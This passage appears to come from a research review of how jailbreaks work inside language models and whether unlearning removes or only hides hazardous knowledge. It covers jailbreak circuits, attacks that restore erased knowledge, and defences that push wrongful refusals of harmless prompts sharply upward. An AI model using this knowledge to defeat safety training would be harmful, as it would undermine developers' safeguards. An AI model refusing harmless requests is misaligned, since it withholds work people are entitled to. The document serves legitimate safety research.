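In some successful jailbreaks, the model begins with a refusal and then answers anyway. In one AutoDAN example, the refusal head was strongly active for the first few tokens, then returned to normal as the model began to comply. Tracing a circuit to "Sure" as the first token in such a case would target an opening the model never wrote, and could miss whatever made it switch from refusing to complying.

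### A circuit for optimised suffixes

Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (*Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, 2025) traced a whole circuit instead of single attention heads, but only for jailbreaks that use optimised suffixes in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They used 100 jailbreak prompts to search the model's 1,592,881 connections for those that lead to an affirmative answer. Circuits found with edge attribution patching reproduced the behaviour poorly when they contained fewer than 10% of the connections.

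A second method, subnetwork probing, did better. It trains a mask over the model's connections, using a loss that favours preserving the model's response to the jailbreak and penalises every connection kept. Mehrbod and colleagues then ablated a circuit of 5% of the connections, or about 80,000, while the model generated its first token, and used the intact model to generate the rest. The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks the model refused.

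| How the first token was chosen | Hacking and theft | Mixed harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 28 | 30 |
| With the circuit for one answer token ablated | 36 | 54 |
| With the circuit for three answer tokens ablated | 48 | 80 |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction in attack success of up to 80%, appears to be the last of these refusal rates. A random first token already produced a refusal rate of 30%, so the circuit accounts for at most 50 percentage points of the 80%. The gain from tracing three tokens instead of one is more relevant to overlap, because it suggests that a circuit traced to "Sure" alone omits important connections.

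The evidence that the circuit is specific to jailbreaks is weaker. With the circuit ablated, the model almost always produced the same repetitive opening, and its full answers were nonsense. Ablating a different 5% of the connections might have done similar damage, and the researchers did not test whether ordinary tasks also need the circuit. The most important components attended to the system prompt, the request and the suffix at once. Those that process the suffix may have no role in attacks without one.

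### Heads behind one narrow attack

Park, Park and Kang (2025), in *ASGUARD*, studied a much narrower attack, which rewords a harmful request in the past tense. They traced circuits for requests where the rewording worked and for requests that the model refused in both tenses, and kept only the attention heads that appeared when the attack succeeded. This left 11 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 7 to 10 in each of three other models.

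Ablating those heads lowered the attack's success rate from 42% to 29% in Llama, from 51% to 41% in Qwen2.5-7B, from 38% to 34% in Gemma-2-9B and from 28% to 22% in OLMo-2-7B. Ablating random heads lowered it by only one or two points, so the heads contribute to the attack, but it still mostly works without them. Probes on two of the Llama heads distinguished past from present tense with about 75% accuracy, which suggests these heads detect a feature that most other jailbreaks don't use.

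Park and colleagues repeated the search in Llama and found four heads for GCG and two for LogiBreak, an attack that restates requests in formal logic. The tense and GCG lists share one head, an IoU of 1/14, or 0.07. The LogiBreak list shares none with either. These figures exaggerate the differences between attacks because Park and colleagues had already removed any head that also appeared in circuits for failed attacks, and components that attacks share are likely to appear in those circuits too. In the tense experiment, every MLP appeared in the circuits for both successful and failed attacks. The lists show that each attack has some heads of its own, but not that the rest of its circuit is distinct.

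The results of their defence suggest the opposite. They train a set of multipliers that rescale the outputs of the tense heads so that the model refuses, fine-tune the model with the multipliers in place, and then remove them. In Llama, the success rate of the tense attack fell from 42% to 8%. Although the model was trained only against that attack, the success rate of GCG also fell from 15% to 1%, and that of LogiBreak from 30% to 15%.

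Either a shared mechanism or a general increase in caution would explain this. The model's wrongful refusals rose from 28.9% to 66.8% on a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. When Park and colleagues applied the same procedure to ten random heads, the tense attack's success rate fell even further, to 5%, and wrongful refusals reached 89.0%. As with the neurons that JPU trains, stopping an attack by training certain heads is little evidence that the attack works through those heads.

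Park and colleagues also retraced the tense circuit after training. Only one of the 11 original heads remained, alongside two new ones, which gives an IoU of 0.08. Yet a probe could still detect tense from one of the heads that had dropped out. Its accuracy went from 71.88% to 73.44%, a difference that could be a single prompt in a test set of 64. A component can thus leave a circuit without losing the information it carried, and the change in overlap would not show this.

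### Evidence that attacks rely on different features

Kirch and colleagues (2025) compared far more attacks, collecting 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 35 attack methods. They trained probes to predict from the model's internal states whether an attempt would succeed. The probes were generally accurate but often did poorly on attack methods left out of their training. If every attack succeeded through the same features, a probe trained on some attacks should work on the others, so this result suggests that not all attacks do.

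A probe might learn to recognise one template's successful variants without identifying why they succeed. But Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to design changes to Gemma-7B's internal states that made the model comply with harmful requests, so the features the probes detected had at least some causal effect.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, doubt that a single explanation fits all jailbreaks and explain them one at a time. Their method, LOCA, starts with a direct request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It copies small parts of the first run's activations into the second until the model refuses. Each part is one token's activation along one direction, taken from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into directions people can often interpret. For token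 i and direction v, the estimated effect of a copy is

d(i, v) = (∇KL · v) × ((h_direct − h_jailbreak) · v)

The first factor is how quickly movement along v changes the KL divergence, which measures the difference between the model's first-token predictions in the two runs. The second is how much the two activations differ along v. LOCA makes the change that it estimates will bring the predictions closest together, then recalculates all the estimates, because one change can alter the effect of the next.

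In a Llama chat model, about six changes were enough on average, while earlier methods usually failed even after 20. In the early layers, the changes that mattered most were at the words of the request. In later layers, they were almost all at punctuation and the fixed tokens that follow every request. This would fit attacks that the model processes differently at first and more similarly in later layers. But a small number of changes per prompt doesn't show that attacks have different mechanisms. Showing that would require checking whether the same directions recur across prompts that use the same attack and differ between attacks.

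Refusals that look the same can also have different causes. In a preliminary note, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a failed jailbreak of a Claude Haiku model. When users asked plainly for instructions to make a weapon, the model's refusal depended on internal features that represent making that weapon. When Anthropic's researchers disguised the weapon's name through its spelling, the model still refused, but features for the weapon directly activated features for harmful requests, and the word "make" contributed almost nothing.

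To check this, the researchers kept the failed jailbreak's spelling but asked a harmless question about detecting the weapon. The model refused that as well, but it answered the same question when they used a disguise from a successful jailbreak. They had expected the failed jailbreak to fall between the direct request and the successful one, but its disguise had made refusal more likely. They could not trace why, because much of the influence came from activity that their method doesn't explain. This is one example in one model, but it is a reason to compute overlap separately for failed and successful jailbreaks.

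### Evidence for shared machinery

Zhao, Ke and Huang (2025) report in *Unraveling LLM Jailbreaks Through Safety Knowledge Neurons* (EACL 2026) that a small group of MLP neurons affects many attacks. They score each neuron by its activation multiplied by the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream. They select the neurons that rank in the top few percent on every harmful request, then exclude those that also rank that high on every harmless request.

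Zhao and colleagues then trained only these neurons and the weights that activate them, using 300 direct harmful requests paired with refusals and no jailbreak prompts. In Vicuna-7B, this training lowered the attack success rate from 33% to 0% for GCG, from 66% to 5% for PAIR, from 95% to 13% for prompts improved by random search, and from 68% to 0% for the role-play template AIM.

The fall across four attacks that the model never saw in training is what we would expect if the attacks share machinery. However, the other defences in the comparison change the prompt or the decoding method, so the results don't show whether training different neurons would have worked just as well. The random-head result in *ASGUARD* is a reason for caution.

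Zhao and colleagues also shifted the neurons' combined output directly. Shifting it in one direction made Llama-2 comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests, and shifting it the other way made the model refuse all 100 harmless ones. The neurons can therefore control refusal, but this doesn't establish that jailbreak prompts work through them.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They disabled refusal in each model to obtain harmful answers, then looked for the weights that produce them by scoring every weight on the whole answer with a version of SNIP that keeps the sign. Weights with negative scores promote harmful answers rather than suppress them. They removed the weights with the most negative scores, except those that were also important for ordinary instructions.

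The researchers needed to remove only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. Harmful answers became much rarer, both when an attacker supplied the start of the answer and when they disabled the model's refusal. They report a similar pattern for five other kinds of attack, including optimised suffixes, ciphers and role-play combined with translation. Removing the next-ranked weights, or random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model, did not reproduce the effect.

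The weights were also shared across kinds of harm. Removing the weights identified from answers about malware substantially reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. In Qwen2.5-14B, the weights for malware and physical harm had a substantial IoU in each layer, while the weights for harmful answers and trivia had almost no overlap. This comparison covers kinds of harm, so it doesn't measure the overlap between attacks.

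Orgad and colleagues scored the text of the answers, so their method finds the weights a model needs to write a harmful answer, whichever attack produced it. Attacks could share all these weights and still get past refusal in different ways. The shared weights also do not hold the harmful knowledge, because models without them could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger, and fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers.

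The mechanism may be less compact in some models. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit safety training, did not show a separable set of weights once the researchers disabled refusal. Across checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, the separation extended beyond refusal only after training on preferences between good and bad answers. Evidence of a shared mechanism in a heavily safety-trained model may therefore not apply to one with less safety training.

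Orgad and colleagues also found that their scores worked much better when they left out the chat template, the standard markers around a user's message. They suspect that including the template makes the method pick out weights that process formatting. This matters for measuring overlap because a long jailbreak template could likewise add formatting weights to a jailbreak circuit.

They also located refusal weights in Llama-3.1-8B with two methods. The two sets overlapped by only 0.02%, although removing either one had similar effects on the model's behaviour. One method removed about 2,600 times as many weights as the other. If the 0.02% is intersection over union, this size difference limited it to about 0.04%, and roughly half of the smaller set lay inside the larger one.

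### What each picture predicts for overlap

These studies suggest that attacks differ in how they change the model's interpretation of a request, but overlap more in the components that generate the answer. The evidence for this overlap is stronger because Orgad and colleagues removed the weights and tested several attacks with suitable controls. The evidence for differences relies more on probes, single examples and lists of heads from which some shared heads had already been removed.

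Suppose the harmful circuit has an IoU of 0.33 with the jailbreak circuit of each of six attacks, and developers train against five of them. If the attacks share their machinery, training should lower the overlap for all six. If each has its own, the overlap should fall only for the five in training:

| Attacks | Before | After, shared machinery | After, separate machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five attacks in training | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
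| One new attack | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Average of all six | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The averages, 0.11 and 0.15, could easily be indistinguishable in practice, even though one attack is completely unaffected in the second case. JPU's benchmark has the same proportions, since five of its six attacks were also in the training buffer, so its averaged curve would have fallen by nearly the same amount whether or not the attacks share a mechanism. Separate curves for each attack, including at least one left out of training, would distinguish the two cases.

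If attacks use different components in early layers but converge in late ones, unlearning should reduce late-layer overlap for every attack, but early-layer overlap only for the attacks used in training. The early-layer drop may be hard to detect, because the components specific to an attack are by definition mostly absent from the circuit for direct harmful requests, so their overlap with that circuit starts low and can't fall much further. Comparing each attack's own circuit before and after unlearning would be a more sensitive test.

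A uniform fall in attack success would not prove that the attacks share a mechanism, because a model that had become more likely to refuse anything suspicious could show the same pattern. In *ASGUARD*, training against the tense attack nearly eliminated successful GCG attacks, although the lists of attention heads for the two attacks had only one head in common. Researchers would also need to check whether refusals of harmless requests had risen.

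Researchers could also measure how much the attacks share before unlearning by computing the IoU between the jailbreak circuits of every pair of attacks. The most informative attacks to hold out would be those that overlap least with the training attacks. In Llama-2-7B, for example, CodeChameleon and GPTFuzzer both weakened the refusal head, while PAIR left it almost unchanged. This may help explain why training JPU on code-wrapping attacks alone nearly stopped GPTFuzzer but only halved the success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, which, like PAIR, uses another model to devise its prompts.

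## Looking inside erased models for what remains

A circuit comparison can show that jailbreaks and direct requests use different components after unlearning, but it can't show whether the erased model still holds the knowledge behind the answer. Researchers can test for that knowledge by restoring part of the erased model to its original state, or canceling a change that unlearning introduced, and checking whether the right answer returns.

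### Restoring the original activations

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, ran an early experiment of this kind on two chat models with 7 billion parameters, Llama-2 and OLMo. They first trained each model to forget ten well-known concepts, using either DPO or gradient ascent with a retain loss. Their analysis treats each MLP as a memory whose output is

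m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

where vᵢ is the fixed vector that neuron i adds to the residual stream (its value vector) and mᵢ is the neuron's activation on the current input (its coefficient). On this view, the value vectors hold the facts and the coefficients determine which facts the model retrieves.

The researchers restored the value vectors, the coefficients or the attention outputs, five consecutive layers at a time, and measured the effect with a recovery score:

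score = 1 − (error after restoring) / (error before restoring)

The error is the average squared difference between the erased model's logits and the original model's. If a restoration cuts the error from 4 to 1, the score is 0.75.

Restoring the value vectors had almost no effect, with scores below 0.001 in every layer. Restoring attention outputs from the middle layers onwards gave scores of at least 0.3. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more, and restoring coefficients and attention together raised the peak score above 0.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning changed how the models retrieve the stored knowledge, not the knowledge itself.

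The experiment shows that changes to the value vectors contributed almost nothing to the forgetting, but it is less clear that the knowledge survived. To know that Paris is the capital of France, the model needs a vector that promotes the word "Paris" and must also add that vector in response to the right question. That second step depends on the coefficients, which unlearning did change. The restored coefficients also came from the original model as it processed the same question, so they may have carried the answer. This is a particular concern in the last layers, which write almost directly to the output. Copying the original model's activity there would bring the logits closer to the original's, regardless of what the erased model had kept.

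### Where the recovered answer comes from

The same doubt applies whenever researchers copy activations from a model that can still answer. *Representational Inertia* (2026) addresses it in models erased with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which pushes a model's internal states towards random targets when it reads hazardous text. Inserting the original model's activations restored the forgotten knowledge, but the paper acknowledges that the original model may have supplied it. In a separate test, a direction computed from the erased model alone recovered part of the lost accuracy. This is better evidence that some knowledge had survived, because nothing was copied from the original model.

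The model that receives the activations can cause a similar problem. *TULIP* (2026) points out that if this model already knows a fact, its later layers may complete the answer by themselves, so a successful patch doesn't show that the copied activation contained the fact. It avoids this by patching into a model that never learned the fact. Beyond a certain layer, which varied widely between inputs, this model turned the copied activation into the right answer just as well as one that had learned the fact. The later layers therefore seem to perform a general readout that doesn't depend on having learned the fact.

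Ideal unlearning would remove the computation that forms the fact and leave the readout intact, since a model that had never seen the fact would have the same readout. Even in a perfectly erased model, then, jailbreaks and direct requests could share late-layer components. By this argument, successful forgetting doesn't require lower overlap near the output, which Wang and colleagues treat as a sign that JPU repaired the model.

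Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turn patching into a score that allows for what the receiving model can do by itself. They use three models: the full model, which learned the facts; a retain model, trained without them; and the erased model. At each layer, they copy the retain model's internal states into the full model and record how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. They call this fall Δ_ret. They then do the same with the erased model's states to get Δ_erased. The score for one fact is

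UDS = Σ Δ_ret · clip(Δ_erased / Δ_ret, 0, 1) / Σ Δ_ret

where the sums run over layers and "clip" keeps the ratio between 0 and 1. UDS stands for Unlearning Depth Score. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means the erased model's states are as uninformative as those of a model that never learned the fact.

Suppose the retain model's states lower the log-probability by 2 at one layer and 3 at another, while the erased model's states lower it by 0.5 and 3. The ratios are 0.25 and 1, so the score is (2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / 5 = 0.70. Unlearning has left the fact mostly in place at the first layer and removed it completely at the second. If the full model could complete the fact without help from the copied states, the retain model's states would not lower the log-probability either. The score excludes layers where Δ_ret is 0.05 or less, which largely answers *TULIP*'s objection.

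Lee and colleagues checked UDS on models that had seen only some of the facts. Llama models that had never seen half of the facts scored between 0.46 and 0.50, close to the ideal value of 0.5. The researchers then compared 20 measures on how well each separated 30 models trained on the facts from 30 trained without them. UDS had an AUROC of 0.971, compared with 0.757 for a measure of how much forgotten text a model reproduces under a jailbreak prompt.

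Another measure, based on Fisher information, uses the parameters most sensitive to the forgotten data. It resembles the attribution scores that researchers use to find circuits, and it scored 0.712. Although it doesn't measure overlap, its result is a reason to prefer interventions over lists of sensitive parameters when testing whether knowledge remains.

The main comparison used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. Developers can easily train a small model without a set of invented biographies, but training a large model without any data about weapons or hacking is expensive. This score is therefore hard to calculate for the Llama-2 models erased with Eraser or JPU.

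### Neurons in models unlearned on cybersecurity

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, avoid the need for a retrained model by comparing each neuron in an erased model with the same neuron before unlearning. They applied this to publicly available models that other researchers had unlearned on WMDP-cyber. WMDP-cyber is the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* describes as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

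An article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives the detailed figures. In the usual test, a model picks one of four lettered answers, and some of the erased models scored close to 25%, the level of guessing. Shone and Dunlap also scored the models without the letters, by comparing the probability each model gave to the text of each answer. Of 23 erased models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

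The two scores can differ because choosing a letter requires the model to also connect its answer to a label. Other mechanisms can disrupt that step without any unlearning. In a preliminary experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant harm, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing. Suppressing a single feature associated with refusal brought it back to 93%. Something like refusal can therefore lower a model's letter score to the level of guessing even when the model still has the knowledge being tested.

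A model can rank the right answer first and still almost never write it unprompted, for example, if it gives that answer a probability of one in a million and the wrong ones even less. *Hidden not Deleted*, a study of a small artificial network, recommends measuring the size of an output separately from how well it distinguishes right from wrong. A model that had never learned the material might also beat 25%, since some wrong answers are less plausible as text. Comparing the erased models with one trained without the material would show how much of the ranking reflects surviving knowledge.

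The neuron interventions provide stronger evidence. Each model has about 460,000 MLP neurons, which is typical of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In several of the erased models, Shone and Dunlap returned only a few dozen neurons, about 0.01% of the total, to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed right answers ranked first again.

The restored neurons are probably too few to have supplied the answers themselves. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that changing a model's answer to a factual question usually requires altering many neurons. According to 新智元, it took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts they tested. If one fact is spread so widely, a few dozen neurons could hardly contain the answers to many different questions about cybersecurity. More likely, unlearning had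 made those neurons interfere with knowledge stored elsewhere.

The companion study also offers an example of what real loss might look like. When the researchers intervened on the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, a plausible wrong answer, instead of García Márquez. In most of the erased models, by contrast, the right answer usually still ranked first.

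### Two ways of hiding an answer

Shone and Dunlap found two main mechanisms. The first resembles a backdoor in which text about cybersecurity triggers activity that disrupts the rest of the model's computation. The methods that looked most successful on multiple-choice questions worked this way.

The forum post *unlearning via rmu is mostly shallow* had described something similar in 2024. It explains that RMU mostly works by flooding the residual stream with "junk" when the model reads hazardous text. An intervention to clear out the junk made the model's answers mostly coherent again and recovered a significant proportion of the hazardous knowledge, but not all of it. RMU may therefore have removed some of the knowledge and hidden the rest, but an incomplete clean-up could also explain why some was not recovered.

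The second mechanism suppresses the answer near the output. It appeared in models unlearned with gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation (NPO), SimNPO (a simpler version of NPO) and TAR. In these models, the right answer seemed to form partway through the network and then be suppressed in the last layers. Some neurons that were already active on every kind of text became 3 to 50 times as active, or up to several hundred times as active with TAR.

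This finding is relevant to jailbreak defences because Eraser uses gradient ascent and Safe Unlearning's loss is modelled on NPO. The study's cybersecurity models included neither defence, and the additional losses in both could change a model differently inside, but the finding gives a specific pattern to look for.

In another experiment, Shone and Dunlap found that two further methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the models' internal states in a common direction on cybersecurity questions. Removing that one direction raised the share of questions on which the right answer came first from 32–47% to 72–84%. This is harder to attribute to a donor than the patching results are, because removing one direction can't insert the answers to hundreds of different questions.

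Each mechanism would affect circuit overlap differently. If unlearning adds a disruption that is triggered by the topic, a direct harmful request would set it off by naming the topic. A jailbreak that hides the topic in a cipher or a programming task might not, so the model could still process it with the original components. Overlap would then fall even though all the knowledge remained. If unlearning suppresses answers near the output, both kinds of prompt could use the same components until the last few layers. Overlap would stay high in the middle of the model, and any change near the end would reflect the suppression.

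Studying single neurons has limits. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Two otherwise unrelated circuits could share this neuron because their answers contain the same word. Erasing it to remove a fact about hacking could also damage a fact about the Bible.

Audits of this kind may also become harder as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many of a model's strongest neurons must be kept on each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. Restoring a few dozen neurons may therefore not be enough to reveal hidden knowledge in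 a much larger model.

The method also requires a copy of the model from before unlearning. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) acknowledges this about its own experiment, in which restoring one saved parameter partly exposed a suppressed signal. Restoring the parameter helps explain where information went, but an attacker who had only the erased model couldn't do it. The paper also warns that its results don't show that LLM unlearning works the same way.

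### Which layers to edit

If unlearning tends to hide knowledge, one response is to train the part of the model where the knowledge first appears. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo and colleagues compared several choices of which part to train. They made Gemma-7B forget which athletes play basketball. They also replaced the sports of 16 athletes with golf and, in Gemma-2-9B, replaced 16 general facts with false ones. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions on which the model still chose the original right answer, so lower is better.

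| Components trained | Basketball | 16 athletes | 16 general facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by attribution patching | 76.7 | 89.5 | 94.4 |
| Found by causal tracing | 84.9 | 94.5 | 48.1 |
| Fact-lookup layers | 11.0 | 10.8 | 29.5 |
| Chosen at random | 82.2 | 87.5 | 65.1 |
| All MLPs | 27.9 | 16.6 | 39.0 |
| Whole model | 19.6 | 15.5 | 41.1 |

Causal tracing corrupts the input, then restores internal states to find which ones bring back the right answer. Like attribution patching, it selects components by their effect on the output. Training the lookup layers worked best in every case, while training the components found by attribution patching did worse than training randomly chosen ones for both the athletes and the general facts.

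But on the two sports tasks, training the whole model came fairly close to training only the lookup layers. Attribution patching therefore did worse than the lookup layers in large part because it confined training to the wrong place. Training only the lookup layers also did less damage elsewhere. After the basketball experiment, accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 61.3% with the lookup layers and 59.5% with the whole model.

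The lowest score for basketball, 11.0%, is also suspicious, because the test offered four sports and a model that had lost the information would score about 25%. All the athletes in the forget set played basketball and none of those in the retain set did, so the model could satisfy both parts of its training by avoiding the word "basketball". Guo and colleagues did use probes to find that the model's internal states held less information about the athletes' sports after training the lookup layers, but a probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it.

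Later studies are more mixed on how useful it is to choose layers. *Behemoth* (2026) used activation patching on a model trained entirely on synthetic facts and found no evidence that different kinds of facts occupy different layers. *TULIP* found that the boundary between forming and reading out a fact varies between inputs, which is another reason to doubt that a fixed set of layers will suit every question.

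*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports that the main benefit of a localised edit is that it protects other abilities. In Qwen3-8B, the localised edit and gradient ascent on the whole model lowered WMDP accuracy to nearly the same level (38.9% and 39.8%), which is still well above guessing. But the localised edit kept 95.8% of the model's general performance, compared with 87.4% for gradient ascent.

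Other researchers edit the stored information itself. The method in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) splits a model's parameters into more interpretable parts, finds the ones that encode a chosen concept, changes them and reassembles the parameters. This addresses the weakness Hong and colleagues identified, which was that fine-tuning left the value vectors almost untouched.

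### Recovery outside the edited layer

Even a precise edit can leave other routes to the same answer. LUNAR retrains a single weight matrix in one layer so that the model responds to questions about the forgotten material with replies such as "I don't know". In a 2026 experiment, retraining a Llama-2-7B model that had been edited with LUNAR recovered more than half of the forgotten answers. The changes were concentrated in layers before the edited one, and the training did not simply reverse LUNAR's edit. The retrained model seems to produce the answers without triggering the redirection.

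Some of this recovery may have been new learning, because the retraining rewarded replies that resembled the correct answers. But the erased model occasionally answered correctly even before retraining, so some knowledge had survived for the training to strengthen. The facts came from invented legal contracts, and knowledge acquired from many sources in pretraining might behave differently.

Measuring overlap only in the edited layer would be misleading in a case like this. The new route might bypass that layer's redirection, leaving the overlap there low even as the answers returned. Or the original pattern of activity might reappear in the edited layer and raise the overlap. The measurement would detect that change but miss the upstream components that caused it. Either way, low overlap straight after unlearning wouldn't show that the model was safe from retraining.

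The published curve for JPU also leaves out some layers, in this case the early ones, where fact lookup began in the Gemma models that Guo and colleagues studied. It would help to measure overlap in every layer and to repeat the measurement after a recovery attempt, to show which parts of the model had changed when the answers came back.

### From multiple-choice facts to harmful answers

Most of this evidence concerns facts, and much of it comes from multiple-choice tests. But jailbreak defences try to stop a model from writing a harmful answer in its own words. Recognising the right option among four is easier than producing a long set of instructions, which requires recalling many details and putting them in order. An erased model could still recognise the right option but lose much of its ability to write the instructions. The 14 models that still ranked the right answer first might therefore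 be less useful to an attacker than that result suggests.

A model can also retain knowledge that does not appear in its free-text answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested models that had unlearned facts about invented authors. After standard unlearning, the models rarely produced the usual sentence that introduces an author's name. When given that sentence with only the name missing, they completed it correctly about 90% of the time. Unlearning had mainly suppressed the form of the answer, and the models still knew the fact. Something similar could happen with harmful requests, since Safe Unlearning and JPU both change how replies begin.

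A closer test would apply the methods in this section to the text of harmful answers. Researchers could compare the probabilities an erased model assigns to a correct passage and to the same passage with its key details changed. They could then restore small groups of neurons and see whether the preference for the correct version grew stronger. If the preference remained in a model trained with Eraser or CKU, it would count against the claim that the model had forgotten. The same result would be expected in a model trained with JPU, even if the defence had worked as intended, because JPU never targets the facts.

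## Testing erased models from outside

If unlearning removed the mechanism behind a harmful answer, new jailbreaks, reworded questions and a little further training should all fail to bring the answer back. These tests don't involve tracing a circuit, so their results can't depend on a cut-off or a target token, which makes them a useful check on a measured overlap. But when an answer seems to be recovered, the model may have learned it from the test itself.

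### Protection against unseen questions

The most favourable evidence comes from experiments with Safe Unlearning. Zhang and colleagues took 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, trained on a random half and tested on both halves. Unlearning protected the model on the unseen half almost as well as on the training half. They call this the ripple effect. In their example, a model that unlearns the steps for theft may also unlearn the steps for making a bomb.

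They also tested RMU, DPO at a weak and a strong setting, and Circuit Breaker, which trains the model so that its internal states on harmful answers become perpendicular to their original values. The table gives attack success rates in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 unseen requests. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer.

| Training | AutoDAN | GCG | PAIR | Prefilling | Perplexity of harmful answers |
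|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogues only | 91 | 73 | 80 | 87 | 1.7 |
| Refusal training | 78 | 68 | 69 | 88 | 1.7 |
| DPO, weak setting | 42 | 34 | 48 | 12 | 2.2 |
| DPO, strong setting | 0 | 2 | 14 | 0 | 855,000 |
| RMU | 11 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 33,700 |
| Circuit Breaker | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 1,760,000 |
| Safe Unlearning | 1 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 589,000 |

Fine-tuning on harmless dialogues may have made the model in the top row less likely to refuse, which would exaggerate the benefit of the other methods. Even so, ordinary refusal training barely helped. The results for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 were similar, except that PAIR still succeeded 26% of the time after Safe Unlearning and 52% after RMU.

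Zhang and colleagues attribute the ripple effect to similarities among harmful answers. The answers cluster together in the model's internal representations, and answers about different crimes share steps and stock phrases, so unlearning some makes the others less likely. For example, the probability of the word "criminal" in the answer to an unseen request about hiring a hitman fell from 0.51 to 0.00004. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mainly a plot of the representations and examples of shared wording.

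The ripple effect helps defence, but it also gives reason to doubt that the model forgot particular facts. Answers about theft contain no facts about explosives, so training on them can't target those facts. It can only remove something that harmful answers have in common. This fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that different kinds of harmful answer depend on the same small set of weights, which do not hold the knowledge itself.

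The perplexity figures support the same conclusion. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a model that guessed evenly among all tokens would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, about 128,000 for Llama-3.1. Safe Unlearning raised the figure to 589,000, which is worse than guessing evenly. A model that only lacked the facts would still predict the ordinary words in a harmful answer fairly well, so training seems to have lowered the probability of the whole text.

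A general increase in caution could explain some of the protection. After Safe Unlearning, Llama wrongly refused 29.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, up from 4.0%. But Circuit Breaker protected the model about as well with only 5.2% wrongful refusals, so caution can't be the whole explanation. The erased models also kept related harmless knowledge. Llama gave useful answers to 97 of 100 harmless questions on neighbouring subjects, such as how a city's water supply works.

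The protection was weaker for some kinds of harm. Zhang and colleagues attacked the Safe Unlearning model with GCG on 240 questions from another benchmark, AIR-Bench 2024. Many failures involved subtle harms, such as sorting people's profiles by nationality, or requests that are harmful only in some contexts or under some policies. In both cases, unlearning has no distinct body of harmful text to target.

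### Recovery with adapted attacks

A low attack success rate depends on which attacks the researchers tried. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) adapted attacks on refusal training to work against unlearning. They measured the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, on the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. Their attacker has full access to the model's weights. For comparison, they used DPO to train a model to refuse questions on the same subjects.

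The original model scored 64.4%, and guessing would score 25%. The table gives accuracy in percent after each kind of attack.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Optimised prefix before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
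| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

Ten examples from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material, undid most of RMU's effect. A thousand fully restored all three models. NPO held up best against every attack in the table, which is mildly encouraging for Safe Unlearning because its loss is modelled on NPO. However, NPO also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.1% to 52.1%. RMU usually did worse than plain refusal training once an attacker intervened, although developers adopted unlearning partly because refusals are easy to undo.

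Łucki and colleagues chose which weights to delete using SNIP, one of the scores that Wang and colleagues used to compare circuits in the Eraser model. They deleted weights that were important on hazardous text but not on general questions, which made up between 0.9% and 2.4% of each model's weights. Accuracy rose by at least 10 percentage points. This suggests that in an erased model, weights with high scores on harmful material can be the ones that block the knowledge, so a "harmful circuit" traced with SNIP after unlearning may partly consist of these blocking weights.

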